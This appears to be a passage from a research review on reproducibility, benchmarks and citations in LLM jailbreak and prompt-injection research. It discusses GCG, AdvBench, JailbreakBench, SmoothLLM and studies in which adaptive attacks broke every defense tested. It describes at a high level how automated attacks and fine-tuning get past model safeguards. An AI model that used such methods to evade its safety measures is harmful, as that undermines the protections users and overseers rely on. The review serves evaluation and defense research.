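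Each of the 72 papers had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only about 16% of the cases. The most common problem was failing to identify the model precisely, which affected 73.6% of the papers throughout and another 12.5% in part. None of those papers mentioned it as a limitation. Nearly half of the 72 papers also drew conclusions about models they hadn't adequately tested.

A name such as "GPT-4" can refer to several versions that behave differently. Evertz and colleagues repeated an experiment on detecting hateful posts from a paper that named its model only as GPT-4. They used three models from that family, and the share of hateful posts detected ranged from 41% to 82%. In a separate test with 16 types of attack, versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo also varied considerably in how well they resisted. Even a careful reproduction with matched settings could therefore miss the published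 number because it used a different version of the named model.

The audit is better evidence that the experiments would be hard for others to repeat exactly than that the results are wrong, since a paper with a pitfall can still reach a correct conclusion. Some pitfalls are almost impossible to avoid, such as not knowing what data a company used to train its model.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes errors in several popular toolkits that researchers use to run attacks, and offers corrected versions of 12 attacks. One error concerns tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text. Attacks such as GCG search for a sequence of tokens, but some sequences can't occur when a person types ordinary text. Existing toolkits checked only part of the input for such sequences and missed cases where the attack text met the text around it. The new check found additional impossible sequences in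 94% of 3,000 GCG runs, though they made up only 2% of all candidates.

Fixing this and related errors raised GCG's ASR by up to 28% in tests on a Llama 2 model, without any change to the attack. Two papers that report results for "GCG" may therefore have used noticeably different programs. A defense tested against the weaker program would look more effective than it was, even before considering attacks designed against it.

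Less obvious differences can also affect results. Many researchers process several requests at once to save time, which can change a model's responses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the usual way of doing this gave the same response as processing requests one by one only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the corrected version. Some models also receive the current date automatically with each request, so an experiment rerun a month later uses slightly different input.

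### Replication and later citations

None of these replications and audits compares its results with the papers' later citation counts. Raff found a link between reproducibility and citations, and Chu, Shen and colleagues found one between runnable benchmark code and citations, but neither finding shows whether an attack gains citations if it reproduces well or loses them if it fails to reproduce.

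The deviations in *Jailbreak Foundry* could be a starting point for such a study. A researcher could test whether the papers with smaller deviations, out of the 26 it covers, have more citations. But the sample is small, most of the attacks reproduced fairly well, and many of the papers are too recent to have collected many citations. A better test would include attacks that failed badly in replication and compare their citations before and after someone published the failure.

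Researchers continued to use the translation attack paper after it was criticized. Souly and colleagues published their failed attempt to reproduce the attack in February 2024, but Chu, Liu and colleagues included a translation attack in their 2025 comparison, as did Nguyen and colleagues in October 2026. Both groups cited the original paper.

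## Citation histories of individual papers

Like the translation attack, AdvBench stayed in use after other researchers criticized it. This set of harmful requests was released with the GCG attack in July 2023 and drew detailed criticism within three months, but Nguyen and colleagues still took their test requests from it in October 2026.

### Four papers and their citation counts

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG and AdvBench. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed one of the first defenses against jailbreaks, and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with a public leaderboard. These papers are all well known. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) is a less obvious choice. Its appendix contains one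 of the earliest detailed criticisms of AdvBench, so it offers a test of whether early criticism changed what people used. The appendix is easy to overlook, but researchers may often cite the paper for its main subject, which is how to remove a model's safety training.

Cases like these can show that something happens, for example that a dataset stays in use after researchers criticize it, and sometimes how. They can't show how often it happens, because famous papers are unusual and few people criticize a dataset that nobody uses. They also can't explain why these papers became famous when similar ones from the same months did not. That would take a random sample of papers from the period, including the forgotten ones.

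| Paper | First public | Venue | Dated count from a named index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | July 27, 2023 | None (preprint) | None found |
| *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* | October 2023 | None found | None found |
| Robey and colleagues | October 5, 2023 | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025 | None found |
| Chao and colleagues | March 2024 | NeurIPS 2024, Datasets and Benchmarks Track | None found |

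The website Awesome LLM Papers lists 112 citations for the paper by Zou and colleagues, while a catalog of security resources on GitHub lists 890. Neither dates its count or names the citation index it used, so the difference could come from the index, the date or both.

The best evidence of scale comes from *Intent Laundering*, where Golchin and Wetter report a February 2026 figure of over 5,700 papers on Google Scholar that cited AdvBench, the similar benchmark HarmBench, or their main derivatives, including JailbreakBench. They don't give separate figures for each dataset. If they added up the individual totals, a paper that cites three of the datasets would count three times.

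Rankless' profile of Alexander Robey, built from OpenAlex data, is even less useful. In May 2026, it listed JailbreakBench without a citation count and omitted SmoothLLM, although Robey co-wrote both. It also included a 2002 paper that is almost certainly by a different Alexander Robey.

### The GCG attack

Zou and colleagues reported that GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply, succeeded on 99 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna. The text it found also worked on commercial models that the researchers could access only through public interfaces. Attack success rates were up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% for Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% for Claude. A month earlier, Carlini and colleagues had reached a success rate of 8% against Vicuna with older methods. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast helps explain why the GCG paper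 drew attention.

Gray Swan's *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* credits the GCG paper with starting a rush of research on attacks and defenses. Gray Swan is describing its own work, which it calls "our 2023 paper", but others give similar credit. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* says GCG pioneered automated searches for jailbreaks.

The computer science bibliography dblp still lists the paper by Zou and colleagues only as a preprint. Its record names four authors, while the current version of the paper names six, adding Carlini and Nasr. Nasr and Carlini cited the paper in 2025, and an index that removes self-citations would remove this one only if it used the longer author list.

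Nasr and colleagues also cite GCG critically. They describe the existing automated attacks, including GCG, as slow, expensive and much less effective than researchers had hoped. They complain that when researchers test a new defense against an automated attack at all, they usually run a general one such as GCG unchanged. Many citations of GCG in defense papers may therefore record real use of the attack, but as a test too weak to show whether the defense works.

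Researchers also reused the paper's judge, a rule that looks for refusal phrases. Chao and colleagues compared it with five other judges on 300 responses that three experts had labeled. The rule matched the experts' majority vote on 56.0% of responses and marked 64.2% of the unsuccessful ones as successful jailbreaks. The best of the six judges, a Llama 3 model with special instructions, matched the majority vote on 90.7%.

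### AdvBench and its critics

AdvBench contains 520 requests, which a language model generated from examples that Zou and colleagues wrote. This method produced a large set quickly, and probably explains why so many of the requests resemble one another.

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (October 2023) notes in its appendix that 24 of the dataset's requests mention bombs, most of them slight variations on one question, and that the dataset lacks requests about large-scale risks such as biological weapons. The paper introduces RefusalBench, a replacement with 886 requests.

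Repetition can distort an ASR. If a model has learned to refuse questions about bombs and nothing else, those 24 requests lower the measured ASR by 4.6 percentage points (24 ÷ 520), while a single request would lower it by 0.2. Repetition also makes the result less precise. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

standard error = √(ASR × (1 − ASR) ÷ number of independent requests)

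With an attack success rate of 50% and 520 independent requests, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. If the 520 requests give only as much information as 130 independent ones, the standard error doubles to 4.4 points.

Golchin and Wetter made the fullest study of the repetition in AdvBench. They scored the similarity of every pair of requests and found that over 45% of requests were nearly identical to at least one other, and over 11% were almost exact copies. With a looser threshold, only about 11% of the requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of math problems from GSM8K.

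The harmful subject matter can't explain most of AdvBench's repetition, because HarmBench also consists of harmful requests and only 16% of it counted as duplicated under the same looser threshold. The comparison with math problems still seems a little unfair, since short instructions to do something harmful are bound to resemble one another. Golchin and Wetter also object that AdvBench's requests are too blunt. A criminal who wanted help with identity theft would be unlikely to ask a chatbot in those words.

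Chao had earlier worked on a much smaller version of AdvBench, pruned to remove most of the repetition. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) criticizes that version because it has only about one request per topic, so a single odd result can decide how a model appears to handle the whole topic.

*LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, reports that AdvBench has 24 questions about bombs, which often differ by only a word or two. The observation was nearly two and a half years old by then, but worth repeating because people still used the dataset.

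### Why people keep using AdvBench

The most obvious reason to keep using AdvBench is that it allows comparison with earlier papers. A team with a new attack can test it on AdvBench and list the result beside the published results for, say, five older attacks. If the team chose a better dataset, it would have to rerun all five, and the code for some may no longer work. Reviewers may also ask for AdvBench results. Each new result on AdvBench then gives the next team more reason to use it.

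*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026) uses 12 requests from AdvBench, chosen because the paper on an earlier attack, Crescendo, had used the same ones. Two of the 12 ask for help with identity theft in different words, so that topic accounts for a sixth of the result. Replacing one of the two would improve the test but weaken the comparison with Crescendo.

Critics also add to AdvBench's citations. *LJ-Bench* ran six attacks on both its own benchmark and AdvBench to show that its own was more demanding. *Behind the Mask* (2025), which presents a set of requests with disguised intent, describes AdvBench as widely used and explains how the new set differs. Anyone who proposes a replacement has to discuss the original, so even a successful replacement would at first raise AdvBench's citation count.

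In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize AdvBench and other datasets for covering some types of harm far more than others. They wrote a balanced set of 60 requests to test judges, but needed more material to train a small judge model. For that, they used all 520 AdvBench requests, each in its original form and under nine attacks, on two models. They then removed some of the refusals from the resulting 10,400 pairs of requests and responses. Researchers who use this judge will depend partly on AdvBench even if they never cite it.

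AdvBench is also used outside attack papers. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) pairs AdvBench requests with harmless versions that have nearly the same wording, such as a request about making a bomb with one about baking a cake. Two of the paper's six example pairs involve bombs.

Habit probably affects citations as well. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), people who test models said they reused existing datasets and noticed their limited variety. One described AdvBench as redundant in its risks and wording. But the interviewees rarely challenged the definitions of harm that came with the datasets.

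Results on AdvBench are less comparable than they seem, because papers can use different judges, numbers of attempts and subsets of its 520 requests. This weakens the comparability argument for continuing to use it. For a few years, papers could report results on both AdvBench and a better dataset, to allow comparison with older work. The extra computation would be modest for attacks that run quickly, but not for GCG.

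### JailbreakBench

Chao and colleagues complained that existing datasets contained duplicates and requests that no text response could fulfill, and that many papers withheld their jailbreak prompts. To address these problems, they built a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic to check whether a model refuses too much. The benchmark also includes an archive of prompts and responses, a standard way of running tests, and a judge.

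JailbreakBench took 18% of its requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. The remaining 55% were new. Researchers who switch from AdvBench to JailbreakBench therefore still use a small part of AdvBench, but without the duplicates.

The paper records the benchmark's early use in unusual detail. Within about two months of the first preprint, two papers had used the archive, one had used the instructions for the judge, and six had used the requests. Google's Gemini team had also used the benchmark. The list comes from the benchmark's authors, who had good reason to look for users, and it omits papers that considered the benchmark but chose something else.

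In the first version of the JailbreakBench preprint, Chao and colleagues stated that HarmBench hadn't released its jailbreak prompts. HarmBench had made them public in February 2024, after its own paper came out, and a later version of the JailbreakBench paper corrects the statement. Anyone who relied on the first version could have repeated the error.

Later work has found fewer faults in JailbreakBench than in AdvBench, although Chu and colleagues criticized the harmful outputs in JailbreakBench's public archive. *Behind the Mask* objects that the benchmark's requests, like AdvBench's, often ask for harmful content directly. This directness matters less if researchers use the requests only as a starting point for attacks that disguise them.

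### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and combines the model's responses to decide whether the prompt is an attack. Robey and colleagues had found that GCG's prompts tend to stop working after small changes like these. In the preprint, they call SmoothLLM the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaks and state that it "sets the state-of-the-art" against GCG and three other attacks. In the 2025 journal version, they claim only that it "offers improved robustness", so a reader who follows a citation to the preprint will find the stronger claim.

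Later researchers built on SmoothLLM and used it as a baseline. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) also changes copies of a prompt, but it rewords them while preserving their meaning instead of altering characters. JailbreakBench includes SmoothLLM among five defenses that anyone can run with a few lines of code. SmoothLLM's four authors all worked on JailbreakBench too, so a count without self-citations would exclude the JailbreakBench paper. It would still include independent papers that tested SmoothLLM because JailbreakBench made it easy.

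The defense by Robey and colleagues has produced widely varying results as a baseline. According to Wizwand, an automatically compiled index of test results, it stopped 98% of PAIR attacks in one test, but in another, 64% of attacks on a Vicuna model it protected succeeded. The index gives too little detail to explain the gap, and automatic extraction can introduce errors. The attacks and models differed, and the judges may have too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* points out that the choice of judge affects how much robustness a defense appears to add.

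These figures don't refute SmoothLLM. It was not among the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked, and Robey and colleagues had tested it against a version of GCG adapted to the defense. SmoothLLM seems to help against attacks that depend on exact characters, but there is less reason to expect it to help against attacks in ordinary language. It is not known whether it would withstand attacks as strong as those in the large re-evaluations.

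### Re-evaluations of published defenses

Researchers have repeatedly tested published defenses with stronger attacks than the original papers used. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses against altered images, all accepted at ICLR that year, and broke six completely and one partly. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) recalls expecting that the answer to the title's question would be "undeniably" two years later.

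In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested 13 then-recent defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke all of them. Ten of the 13 papers had included attacks designed against their own defense, which almost nobody had done in 2017, but those attacks were too weak.

| Re-evaluation | Type of defense | Tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
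| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Altered images | 9 | 7 (one partly) |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Mostly altered images | 13 | 13 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | Prompt injection | 8 | 8 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 12 | 12 |

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that the attacks by Zhan and colleagues had a success rate above 50% against all eight defenses. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the rate was above 90% for most of the 12 defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. For two prompt-injection defenses, the rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95% with adaptive ones. More than 500 people also competed to break the defenses, and found 265 successful attacks on one of those two and 178 on the other.

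The studies define "failed" differently. Tramèr and colleagues counted a defense as broken if its accuracy under attack fell well below the published figure, so a broken defense could still have helped a little, though most of the 13 added no protection at all. They also stress that the underlying ideas might still have merit in some other form. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

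Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated a clear idea, and took only one if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, so the 13 weren't a random sample. They reported every defense they had initially selected, so they didn't hide any that survived. But even if they had drawn the 13 at random, the failure of all 13 would still be compatible with about a fifth of all such defenses holding up. The results are strong evidence that acceptance at a leading conference doesn't show that a defense works, and weaker evidence that every published defense would fail.

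Carlini partly blames the conferences' review process. Each of the three conferences received 50 to 100 defense papers at a time, too many for the few reviewers who could judge the tests properly. Authors also had little reason to look hard for weaknesses, because a defense they had broken themselves would be almost impossible to publish. Carlini adds that reviewers tended to reject papers that claimed protection only under limited conditions, which favored bold claims that were likely to be wrong.

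Smaller studies from 2026 had similar results, with one exception. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest attack success rate, averaged across existing defenses on one model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The researchers were proposing a rival defense, so they had some interest in the others doing badly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations meant to stop a chatbot from revealing secrets. The only one that held up used a filter in ordinary software to check each reply before the user saw it, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. A program can search for a known password much more easily than it can recognize every harmful answer, so this success may not carry over to jailbreaks.

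### Citing a defense after it fails

A citation to a broken defense is misleading only if the citing author treats the defense as sound. Measuring how often this happens requires citation contexts (the sentences around each citation), which Semantic Scholar supplies for many papers. Nobody appears to have used them to study jailbreak defenses, so the evidence consists of individual examples.

Some authors who cite a broken defense mention its failure. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) discusses Circuit Breakers, a well-known defense, together with a later study that broke both of its released models with a 100% attack success rate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* uses MetaSecAlign as a baseline, although Nasr and colleagues had already broken it. The paper reports that MetaSecAlign does well on fixed attacks and poorly on adaptive ones.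 But both papers are about adaptive attacks, so their authors were more likely than most to know about such failures.

Surveys may reach more readers who don't know about later results. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024) describes SmoothLLM as an effective defense that greatly reduces the success of attacks, and mentions no contrary results. Its authors may not have known of any in June 2024, but a newcomer who reads the survey today won't learn from it how much later results have varied.

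Authors can also overstate a refutation. *Beyond Pattern Matching* says Nasr and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against all 12 defenses, but they reported this for most of them. The error doesn't change the general conclusion, but it hides the fact that some defenses held up somewhat better than others.

Researchers also take time to learn that a defense has failed. The website of MATS, a research training program, showed 29 citations to Nasr and colleagues in March 2026, about five months after the preprint appeared, or roughly 0.2 per day. The citation index behind that count isn't given. A study could collect papers that cited the 12 defenses before and after October 2025 and count how many mention that adaptive attacks defeat them. It would need to date each paper by when it was finished, because a paper published at a 2026 conference may have been submitted before the defense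 was known to fail.
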